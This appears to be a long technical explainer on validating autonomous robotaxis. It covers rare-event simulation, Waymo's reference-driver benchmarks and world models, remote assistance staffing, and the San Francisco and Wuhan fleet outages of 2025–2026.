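| Trips with a red-light runner | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Trips that end in a crash | 1 in 5,000,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.000002 |
| Crash probability, on average | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Variance of one trip's result | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Trips needed for a standard error of 10% | 500 million | 900 |

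The variance is the average of the squared results minus the square of the average result. For the altered simulator, this is 0.1 × (2 × 10⁻⁶)² − (2 × 10⁻⁷)². Averaging over n trips divides the variance by n, so the number of trips needed is the variance divided by (0.1P)².

### How a bad choice hides failures

Suppose the car has a second weakness that the team doesn't know about. On one trip in a million it meets a stop paddle in low sun, and it crashes on 40% of those trips. The true crash probability is 6 × 10⁻⁷. The altered simulator puts a red-light runner in half its trips, so the paddle appears on only one trip in two million, and a batch of 900 trips almost certainly contains none. The team reports 2 × 10⁻⁷, give or take 10%, which is a third of the true value.

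About one batch in 5,600 would include a paddle crash. That crash would have a weight of 2 and would make the batch's estimate about 3,700 times too high. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates, so the method is right on average, but that doesn't help a team that runs only one batch.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that a simulation can underestimate the probability of failure without any warning in the data. In the proof, failures lie in both tails of a bell curve, but the simulation concentrates on one of them. The estimate approaches the probability of that tail alone, and its measured error looks small. If failures start at 4 standard deviations above the mean and 3 below it, sampling around the upper point gives an estimate about 1/44 of the true probability.

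Longer scenes are also harder to test because a trip's weight is the product of the weights of all the altered decisions in it, and such products vary widely. If each decision's weight has an average square of 1.5, the weight of a trip with 50 independent decisions has an average square of 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million. Liu and Feng note that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most earlier methods could handle only short scenes with a few road users.

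### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, reduced this problem by altering only a few of the surrounding cars' decisions. In their simulator, these cars normally behave like recorded human drivers, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Every unaltered decision has a weight of 1, so the product of the weights stays manageable.

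The network learned when to intervene through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for reducing the variance of the crash estimate. Ordinary training failed because critical moments were too rare, a problem known as the curse of rarity. The researchers therefore deleted the moments that had no bearing on a crash and joined the critical ones together, which is why the method is called "dense" reinforcement learning. On a simulated two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps.

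Estimating the crash rate on that highway to within 30% took 190 million tests of 400 metres each in ordinary simulation. With the trained traffic, it took 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic, but the number of tests fell by a smaller factor, presumably because some crashes had much larger weights than others.

The team also tested a real Lincoln running the open-source driving system Autoware on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual cars. The team needed 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. It calculated that with ordinary traffic, each track would have required more than 20 million tests.

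One version of the network, which learned from traffic that it was changing, underestimated the crash rate. The researchers noticed because they could compare its estimate with the result of ordinary simulation. A company testing a much safer car may not be able to run enough ordinary simulations to make that comparison, because crashes would be much rarer.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match those from ordinary simulation in the same simulator. That is an achievement, but the simulator can still differ from real streets. The study varied vehicle movements and road layouts but left weather and temporary roadworks for later, so its tests would never have included a paddle. University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) announced that outside researchers would soon be able to run similar tests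 remotely on its track. Developers have since added generative models, which can vary a scene's appearance as well as its traffic.

### Certifying an upper limit

To account for hidden failures, Arief and colleagues estimate an upper limit on the failure probability. Their method treats the driving software as a black box, so the tester needs to know only whether each test failed and how likely each test condition is in real driving.

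Suppose the tests vary how hard the car ahead brakes and how much its driver has already closed the gap to the robotaxi. If the robotaxi stops safely in one test, it should also stop safely when the car ahead brakes more gently and the gap is larger. On a plot of the two variables, these milder conditions form a rectangle, which the method treats as safe. It treats everything outside the rectangles from all the safe tests as a possible failure.

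The region of failures has a jagged edge, which makes sampling inefficient, so a neural network draws a smoother boundary that still encloses the whole region. The method finds the most likely failure in each part of the region and samples around each one. The estimated failure probability may be too high, but it has only a small, chosen chance of being much too low.

In a two-variable experiment, a standard method found only one of the two failure regions. Its estimate was about 50% too low, even though its reported relative error was mostly under 5%. The certified limits contained the true value every time.

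The guarantee holds only if harsher conditions are always at least as dangerous as milder ones, which is often untrue in traffic. A pedestrian who runs may be across before the car arrives, while one who walks is still in the lane. If the car handled the runner safely in a test, engineers would then wrongly conclude that it was safe with the walker too. The method is better suited to problems like braking behind another car, where engineers can justify ranking conditions by danger, than to driving in a whole city.

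### Searching for failures with diffusion models

A team can also look for failures without estimating how often they occur. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) did this in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems* with a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in steps. They kept the car in a photograph unchanged and had the model generate new surroundings, such as fog, snow or glare. At each step, they adjusted the image to increase the error of an object detector, the program that finds and labels the car.

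The detector failed on 6.58% of the images, which would be five of the 76 compared. It missed the car, called it a truck or reported objects that weren't there, in one case an aeroplane. It often still failed when the car's colour or the season changed.

To check realism, the researchers compared the generated images with the original photograph and found that the failure images were no less similar to it than the others were. With so few failures, that comparison could easily have missed a difference, and both groups could be unrealistic in the same way. The researchers also tested an image detector on its own. A robotaxi with lidar, or one that had tracked the car for the previous two seconds, might not have failed.

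A search that adapts to the software also produces a different test for every version. Kusano and colleagues want to compare one release with the next, so they keep a fixed set of scenes in Waymo's main collision test and look for new failures by other means.

### Waymo's attentive driver

No driver can avoid every crash, so a simulated test needs a standard for good enough driving. Waymo's standard was a model called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on the conflict), which represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger when it arises. Engineers fitted the model's response time to recordings of real drivers. The model responds sooner when a danger develops quickly, such as a car darting out, than when it builds up gradually.

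In each scene, another road user does something surprising. The engineers simulate the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best of the three outcomes, so the result doesn't depend on picking the right direction in advance. They then run Waymo's software in the same scene. Waymo groups the scenes by type of conflict, and in every group the software must have no more collisions, and no more crashes with a substantial risk of serious injury, than the model. The threshold for that risk is 10% for most pedestrians and for cyclists, 5% for crashes between vehicles and 1.5% for child pedestrians.

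The choice of scenes matters because both sides get the same result in a scene that any driver would survive, or that nobody could. Waymo checked for such scenes by making the model respond faster or slower. If this didn't clearly change the collision rate in a group of scenes, the engineers added more scenes to that group.

To prepare for its launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo started with the scenes from its service in suburban Chandler, Arizona, and looked for what was different in the new areas. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco, so staff staged people breaking away from a group into the road. They also staged someone jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. The final set had over 13,000 scenes in 35 groups, and Waymo's software met the standard. Kusano and colleagues don't publish the scores for each group, so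 outsiders can't tell by how much the software exceeded it.

In a published check of its test scenes for gaps, Waymo reviewed 419 collisions that its simulations predicted after test drivers took over, all started by another road user. The scene set didn't cover 106 of them, or 25%, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways. Waymo added the missing scenes, but a quarter is a large share for a company with more than ten years of road testing. The set also doesn't record how often each scene occurs, so the result isn't a crash rate.

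### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of real fatal crashes. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler between 2008 and 2017, and replaced the drivers with the software one at a time. When the software replaced the 52 drivers who made the first unexpected move, it avoided every crash. This result is not very surprising, because a car that obeys signals and stays in its lane will usually not start such a crash.

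In the other 39 simulations, the software replaced a driver who had to respond. It prevented 82% of those crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the software-driven car from behind, as in the original crash.

The drivers in fatal crashes may have been drunk or distracted, so outperforming them is a weak test. The later comparison with NIEON, a model of a sober and attentive driver, is a harder one. In 16 conflicts from the same crashes, the software prevented 12 crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. A difference of two crashes is small, especially when the reconstructions rely on police reports, but the software's injury risk was lower in every case.

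### What the attentive driver leaves out

The modelled human driver starts at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen before the conflict began. The test therefore compares how well each responds, but leaves out the choice of speed and position, which is a large part of good driving. Koopman makes this objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* to Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash, in which the modelled human started at 17 mph, the same speed as the Waymo car. Koopman also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

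In June 2026, Waymo introduced a successor called ReD, for "reference driver" (Waymo, 2026). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to minimise surprise. According to Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*, the model updates its estimates as a scene develops and handles uncertainty about what others intend to do. This should make its responses more human than those of a model with a fitted reaction time. But Waymo still presents ReD as a benchmark for avoiding collisions, and however good the model is, a test that starts both drivers at the same speed would not answer Koopman's objection.

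### World models as simulators

A generative world model is a neural network that produces the next moments of a scene in response to what the car does. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced one adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. Because Genie 3 had learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, Waymo's model can generate scenes that no Waymo car has recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

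Engineers can control the simulator by changing the car's own driving, the layout of the scene (including signals and other road users), or, through a written prompt, the weather and time of day. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. To test the paddle case, a team could start from a phone video of real roadworks, lower the sun, add oncoming cars and have the robotaxi pull out.

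Older simulators that rebuild a recorded scene fail when the car strays too far from the original route, because the recording doesn't show what the car would see there. A world model can generate plausible views and keep the test running, but the result may depend on a detail the model invented. If the lettering on a road worker's paddle changes between frames, or the worker keeps waving traffic into a car that has already pulled out, the team can learn little about the car from a crash in the simulation.

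The generated lidar data is harder to check than the camera images, because few people know what an elephant's lidar returns should look like. Waymo describes the output as realistic but gives no measurements of how well it matches real sensor data. In the announcement, Waymo also gives no method for estimating how often a generated scene would occur. Without a separate estimate of that frequency, a team can use the scenes to find failures but can't calculate importance-sampling weights for them.

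### Measuring the gap between simulator and street

Waymo compares its main simulator with reality before each launch. According to Kusano and colleagues, staff repeat about 70 scenes on a track with the same software, using soft mannequins that the car can safely hit. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions in total as the track. In most scenes, the simulated car must also have travelled at least as far as the real one at the same moment, so that the simulator doesn't overstate how well the car brakes. Waymo found that its simulator tended to overstate risk.

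This check is sensible, but the totals can match even when individual scenes don't. A simulator that produced ten false crashes and missed ten real ones would meet the collision requirement. Tests with soft mannequins also provide little evidence about high-speed conflicts between vehicles, and 52% of the 13,000 scenes involve another vehicle. Waymo separately ran the full set about ten times and found that collision scores usually varied by no more than 1.5%. This shows that the simulator is consistent, but it could still be making the same errors in every run.

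Errors in simulated human behaviour are harder to catch on a track, because the people there follow a script. Liu and Feng point out that even a tiny absolute error matters for rare behaviour. In the red-light example, if drivers actually ran the light on three trips in a million instead of one, the true crash rate would be three times the estimate. Importance sampling would still give the lower figure with a 10% error, because it assumes the simulator's probabilities are correct.

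Running more simulations can't reveal the effect of a factor that the simulator holds fixed or leaves out. A million simulations of Santa Monica that all begin at 17 mph can't show how much approaching at 12 mph would help. A team should therefore list what cannot vary in each test and ask whether a real crash could depend on any of it. For a paddle test, the list might include the worker's gestures, dirt on the camera and an impatient driver behind the taxi.

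The best evidence that a simulator is accurate is a correct prediction that could have been wrong. Before supervised testing begins in a new district, the team could record how many hard stops the simulator predicts there. If it predicts 40 in 100,000 miles and the test cars make 80, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, and the team should find the cause before using the simulator to support a launch.

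A team can also check whether the simulator would have caught past failures. Waymo could run the software that drove past school buses in Austin through newly built school-bus scenes and see whether it drives past the buses again. The team must not have used those failures to build the simulator. It also needs scenes that the real car handled well, because a simulator that crashes every car would reproduce every failure. If the simulator reproduced all of 59 failures chosen at random, the team could be 95% confident that it would reproduce at least 95% of failures like them. That result would justify relying on the simulator for those kinds of failure, but scenes with a worker's paddle would need a separate test.

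## Deciding what the car does when it does not understand

However well a team trains and tests its car, the car will sometimes reach a scene that its software can't interpret, and the team has to decide in advance what the car does then. A sensible order is for the car to detect that the scene is unfamiliar, slow down, and ask a remote assistant for help while the software keeps working on the problem. If the assistant's answer or a better view resolves the problem, the car carries on. Otherwise it pulls over, and it stops in the lane only if it can't reach a better place.

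### Noticing that a scene is unfamiliar

A network that classifies signs gives each possible label a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The usual conversion, called softmax, gives label k the probability

e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the score for label k and the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose the labels are "stop sign", "speed limit sign" and "advertisement", and a road worker's paddle scores 8, 2 and 1. The network then gives "stop sign" a probability of 99.7%. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so the network can't report that the object is none of these. A rule that requests help whenever the top probability falls below 90% would not trigger.

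The usual training penalty keeps shrinking as the probability of the correct label approaches 100%, so the network learns to produce large scores. These scores often keep growing as an object gets further from the boundary between two labels, even where there is no training data. With two labels whose scores differ by z, the probability of the higher one is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A difference of 3 gives 95%, and an object twice as far from the boundary can get a difference of 6, which gives 99.8%. The network can therefore assign a higher probability to its chosen label when an object looks less like the training data. According to Koopman, getting a robotaxi to recognise when it needs help is a huge technical challenge that is far from solved.

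Checking the network's average accuracy can miss a rare type of sign that it always gets wrong. Suppose the network is 99% confident in its reading of each of a million signs and gets 990,000 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy exactly. If 100 of those signs were handheld paddles, it could have misread all of them.

Engineers can also train four networks on the same data from different random starting points and check whether their predictions differ. Suppose their average probability for "stop sign" is 50%. If each network gives 50%, the sign is probably faded or half hidden, and driving closer may help. If two give nearly 100% and two give nearly 0%, they have extrapolated differently, which suggests that the training data doesn't cover the object. To measure the disagreement, engineers calculate the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the average prediction and subtract the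 average entropy of the separate predictions. The result is 0 bits when all four networks give 50% and nearly 1 bit when they split. But if none of the training data included stop paddles, all four may make the same mistake and classify a paddle as an ordinary stop sign.

The software can also measure how far its internal representation of a scene lies from those of the training scenes. This may flag a flooded street but is less likely to flag a crossing guard with a lowered paddle, because the training scenes include guards, paddles and kerbs.

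Failed predictions can reveal some of the errors that these methods miss. Suppose the software gives each oncoming car a 1% chance of crossing into the robotaxi's lane, and three in a row do so. If the cars moved independently, the chance would be one in a million. Drivers follow each other, so the real chance is higher, but three cars in the wrong lane are still good evidence that the software has misunderstood the street. The robotaxi can then wait without identifying the paddle, provided it was going slowly enough to see the cars in time.

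The team also has to choose how sensitive the detector should be. In the earlier invented example, a fleet drove 4 million miles a week and met 80 surprises. A detector that caught 72 of them and raised a false alarm every 1,000 miles would produce 4,000 false alarms a week. One that caught 79 might raise a false alarm every 50 miles, or 80,000 a week. If each took 30 seconds to answer and they were spread evenly, four assistants on duty around the clock could handle them all. But nearly every request would be a false alarm, so the assistants might start approving them without looking properly.

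### Stopping is not always safe

Slowing down helps even before anyone has worked out what is wrong. A car that slows from 30 to 15 mph cuts its braking distance from 12.8 m to 3.2 m and has twice as long to observe whatever is ahead. Whether it should then stop depends on where it is.

| Where the car becomes unsure | Danger of stopping there | Usually a better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Behind roadworks, facing a paddle | A queue builds up | Wait, and request help |
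| In a freeway lane | Another vehicle hits it from behind | Keep moving to the shoulder or an exit |
| On a rail crossing | A train hits it | Drive clear of the tracks first |
| In front of a fire engine | The crew arrives late | Move aside, or clear the junction |
| After hitting a pedestrian | The car blocks the lane | Stay still until a person has checked, as the Cruise crash showed |

On a 65 mph road, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 m to stop. If a stationary robotaxi comes into view 80 m ahead, around a bend or from behind a truck that changes lanes, the driver can't stop in time.

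Rail crossings are more demanding, because a loaded freight train can take a mile to stop. A robotaxi should stay off the tracks until there is room for it on the far side. If it becomes unsure while on the tracks, it should drive off them before doing anything else, even if its confidence in the path ahead is low. A general rule such as "stop when confidence falls below 80%" would stop the car on the tracks.

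A car that blocks a fire engine also takes up firefighters' time. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with California's utilities regulator on behalf of the city's emergency services, crews try to direct the car with hand signals, then try to reach the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company's staff can't move the car remotely, they may release it so that a firefighter can drive it away. The city also sends companies "avoid the area" messages about emergency scenes, but these don't help with a car that is already stuck there.

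All these stops might count as a minimal risk condition. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he had spent four years pushing for SAE's definition of the term to include a minimum standard. He argues that if a car waiting for remote assistance pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, its system is arguably Level 3, even if the company calls it Level 4.

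### What remote assistants can do

A remote assistant leaves the driving to the car's own system, while a remote driver steers and brakes the car over a video link. If a worker is holding a traffic paddle, the car might send the assistant a question about whether the worker is directing traffic, but it would still have to check for oncoming vehicles before moving.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use such staff, and their replies are the most detailed public account so far. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its assistants can give only information or advice. Waymo's reply describes tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A Waymo car can reject or delay a suggestion, and in one published example it waited because a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path.

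Among the companies that replied, Tesla is the exception because its staff can drive a car directly as a last resort. The table combines the letters with delay figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report that Senator Edward J. Markey's office published afterward.

| Company | Where assistants work | One-way delay | Direct movement of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Median of 150 ms in the US and 250 ms abroad | Staff can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph; never used outside training |
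| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given | Up to 10 mph, starting from a standstill |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | None |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | None |
| Aurora | Texas and Pittsburgh | Not given | None |

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. About half worked in the Philippines. A separate team in the United States handles crashes and other complex events. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their assistants intervene. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers, but without the total number of requests, nobody outside the company can work out how many are left for assistants.

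The delay matters much more for remote driving than for assistance. A driver in the Philippines would see the street as it was 250 milliseconds earlier, and each command would take about as long to reach the car. In the earlier pedestrian example, half a second of delay turned a near miss into a 20 mph impact. Waymo says that a request for assistance takes "a matter of seconds" from start to finish, so an extra tenth of a second each way makes little difference. Markey's office also objected that Waymo's overseas staff hold Philippine rather than American driving licences. This seems the more serious concern, because an assistant who misunderstands a local traffic rule will give a wrong answer however fast the connection is. Waymo replied that it trains these staff in local road rules.

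Waymo's assistants must pass a test for each type of request before handling it live, and they requalify every six months. Their training includes simulations that replay recorded events. Anyone who makes a mistake loses their certification until they retrain. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and spent several days at one of the centres. Tesla requires its assistants to have held a US licence for at least three years and checks a random sample of their cases. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours at their screens. None of the letters gives an error rate, so the quality of the training is hard to judge from outside.

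### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman argues that remote assistance makes a service safer only if the car asks for help when it should, the assistant understands the scene and has enough time and control to deal with it, and the company keeps dangerous mistakes by assistants rare.

A car that confidently misreads a paddle doesn't request help, and Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars continuously, so probably nobody will notice the mistake before the car pulls out. An operator can estimate how often this happens by having people review a random sample of ordinary driving and mark the moments when the car should have requested help. Even complete request logs can't show this, because they omit cases where the car made no request.

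Understanding the scene may require information that is no longer in view. Koopman's examples are a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile back, and a pedestrian on the ground who might have tripped or been hit. He thinks an assistant could need tens of seconds or longer in a complex case. Waymo says its exchanges typically last seconds, and it measures assistants on handling time as well as correctness. Measuring handling time is reasonable for a question about a dirty seat, but when a person is lying in the road, it could discourage an assistant from replaying the previous half-minute.

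Even an assistant who understands the problem may not be able to fix it. If a car has stopped across a junction and rejects every suggested path, the only option left may be to send someone to drive it away. Tesla says it avoids that wait by letting a remote driver control the car directly. The driver depends on a video link, but at 10 mph the car travels only 2.2 m during a half-second delay. That seems a reasonable risk for moving a stationary car out of a live lane if the area around it is clear.

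The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from assistants. But according to Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. A car can use its own sensors to check a suggested path for obstacles, but not to check the answer to "Is this light red?", because it asked only after its sensors had failed to settle the question. If assistants answered 80,000 requests a week and got 99.9% right, 80 answers a week would be wrong.

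Koopman's claim that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of these four conditions is too broad. In Santa Monica, the child ran out only a moment before the impact, so no remote assistant could have helped.

### When 1,000 cars request help at once

A company that staffs its centres for an average day can be overwhelmed when one event leaves many cars needing help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars request help at the same moment and 70 assistants spend 30 seconds on each. The assistants answer 140 cars a minute, so the last car waits about seven minutes for an assistant, and the average wait is a little over three minutes.

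In a power cut, each car that gets an answer soon reaches another dark traffic light and sends another request. Suppose it drives for five minutes between requests. The assistants release 140 cars a minute, so about 140 × 5 = 700 cars are driving at any time. The other 300 are stationary, with 70 being helped by an assistant and 230 in the queue. The queue stays about this long for as long as the lights are out.

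The queue would nearly disappear if the cars drove for ten minutes between requests, sending about 95 requests a minute, or if there were 91 assistants instead of 70. A fairly small change in the request rate or the number of assistants can therefore determine whether hundreds of cars block the streets, but the company has to make it within minutes. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, moves requests to another centre, brings in more staff or reduces the number of available cars. Taking cars out of service early is probably the most reliable option, because it works even if no extra staff are free.

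The order in which staff answer the cars' requests matters too. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in San Francisco. If the car at the front of a line is 900th in the queue, answering the cars behind it first doesn't help, because they are still blocked. He speculated that poor handling of the queue could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone.

### San Francisco, December 2025

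On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an assistant before going. The company had added this step as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The timeline below combines what Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission with the account SFMTA filed two weeks later.

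| Time (p.m.) | Waymo's account | The city's account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some signals are dark, but the cars have no notable trouble | – |
| 2:20 | – | Firefighters reach the substation behind the power cut and have to move a Waymo to let other units in |
| About 3:00 | Cars start returning to depots because Waymo's own buildings have lost power | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline |
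| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down | – |
| 5:14 | – | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 | – | Crews set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo blocks one of the units |
| 5:53 | – | A dispatcher who called about the Grant Avenue car is still on hold |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the removal of its cars | – |
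| 6:00 to 8:00 | – | Reports of problems with driverless cars peak |

At 5:46, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the Grant Avenue car, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. Dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

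Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

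Waymo points out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. This is fair, and the city accepts that it can't cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. But it is hard to judge the harm from the number of stops without knowing how long they lasted, because a two-minute stop counts the same as a 40-minute one in front of an ambulance. At a public hearing in March, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

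A shortage of assistants probably doesn't fully explain the delays during the surge. If all 829 cars had requested help at once, 70 assistants taking 30 seconds each would have reached the last one in five and a half minutes. Longer delays would require repeated requests, slower answers, cars trapped behind other cars, or some mixture of these. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also slowed its hotline, so people trying to report the worst blockages had to wait as well. An operator should staff that line separately and give its calls priority.

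Waymo called the combination of circumstances "a novel challenge". The city disagrees, citing June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for 38 minutes in total, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text. A power cut is also an obvious hazard for any city. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports him, since Waymo knew about dark signals at noon and kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after the requests surged.

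Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue a great deal, but how safe it is depends on how often assistants used to tell a car not to go, a figure Waymo hasn't published. If they almost never did, most of the confirmations were unnecessary. If they did so once in 200 requests, some cars that skip the confirmation will now enter junctions when they should have waited.

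The fix also applies only to power cuts. During Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, several Waymo cars in San Francisco needed towing after their batteries died in heavy traffic, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. A company that plans only for the last emergency will not be ready for an earthquake, which could take out signals, roads and phone networks together.

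### Wuhan, March 2026

Three months later, many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped and that police blamed a "system failure". Police said nobody was injured, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the cars from behind.

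Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes how a car carrying a passenger called Lu Guanggu stopped on an elevated ring road. Nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, and the 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. According to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), another passenger reported that they pressed the emergency button several times but the system hung up, and that they called customer service more than 20 times before getting through.

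The cause is still uncertain. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops pointed to a broken link between the cars and Baidu's servers, not a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that the lost link triggered the cars' minimal risk strategy, which made them stop where they were. But neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the details by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). If the commentary is right, the fallback worked as designed, but the design was flawed, because a car whose sensors and brakes still work can pull over without a server.

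China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April and resumed gradually after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June. By 3 August, passengers could again book Apollo Go cars in three of Wuhan's districts.

Judging by Waymo's account, its cars in San Francisco stayed connected to their assistants, but the answers came late. Waymo told Markey that if its cars lose contact with their assistants, they can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Before launch, an operator can test such a claim by disconnecting test cars with safety drivers on board in tunnels, on bridges, in turning lanes and on fast roads, and recording where each one stops. It should then disconnect many cars at once, because 50 cars may all head for the same few parking spaces.

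### Is remote assistance only advice?

Operators describe remote assistance as optional. Aurora says its truck should remain safe if nobody answers, because it would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox says its cars can reach a minimal risk condition without a connection. This is a good argument as far as collisions are concerned. A car that had to wait for a remote answer before avoiding a child would be useless, and none of the companies says its vehicles work that way.

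Koopman rejects the comparison with phoning a friend and calls the assistants safety-critical because they make decisions in situations that the software can't handle. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that the power cut showed a need to regulate how companies use remote staff. Markey's office plans a bill that would set standards for assistants' location, delay and qualifications, and require companies to report on how they use assistants.

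The evidence from San Francisco supports the critics. Waymo told California's regulator that when a car's software is uncertain about a junction, the car waits until an assistant has dealt with its request. Those cars needed an answer to proceed, and some obstructed other traffic while they waited. A company that accepts this should list "no assistant answers for ten minutes" as a hazard and rate its severity as it would any other failure's.

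China has gone further than the United States in writing such requirements down. A mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, due to take effect on 1 July 2027, specifies when and how a car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, according to 央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). According to 凤凰网, the June draft required a car to handle the situation with its onboard system when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. Under that rule, a car that stopped in a live lane merely because it had lost its connection to the server would probably not qualify for approval.

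## Deciding whether the service is safe enough to launch

No operator can prove by test driving alone that its robotaxi kills fewer people than human drivers do. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A car with the same rate would complete m million miles without a fatal crash with probability e^(−m/100), which falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. An operator would therefore need about that many miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its car was no worse than a human driver. That is more than Waymo's total driverless mileage through June 2026, and it is unclear how many of the old miles still count after a major software update.

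The operator therefore has to rely on indirect evidence from simulations, track tests, supervised driving and engineering analysis. It organises this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### A small safety case

Suppose an operator wants to launch in a new district, and part of its safety case covers road workers holding stop paddles. All figures here are invented.

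| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In its first million miles in the district, the service poses no unreasonable risk at roadworks where workers direct traffic with paddles |
| Argument | The car rarely misreads a paddle. If it does, a separate check for oncoming traffic usually keeps it from pulling out. A mileage cap limits how often this can happen |
| Evidence | The car misread none of 300 independent test clips. In simulation, the traffic check prevented 95% of crashes |
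| Assumptions | The cars meet a paddle every 5,000 miles. An oncoming vehicle is close 10% of the time. The traffic check works equally well when the car has misread the paddle |
| Indicators | Misread paddles per encounter, paddles per 10,000 miles, and failures of the traffic check |

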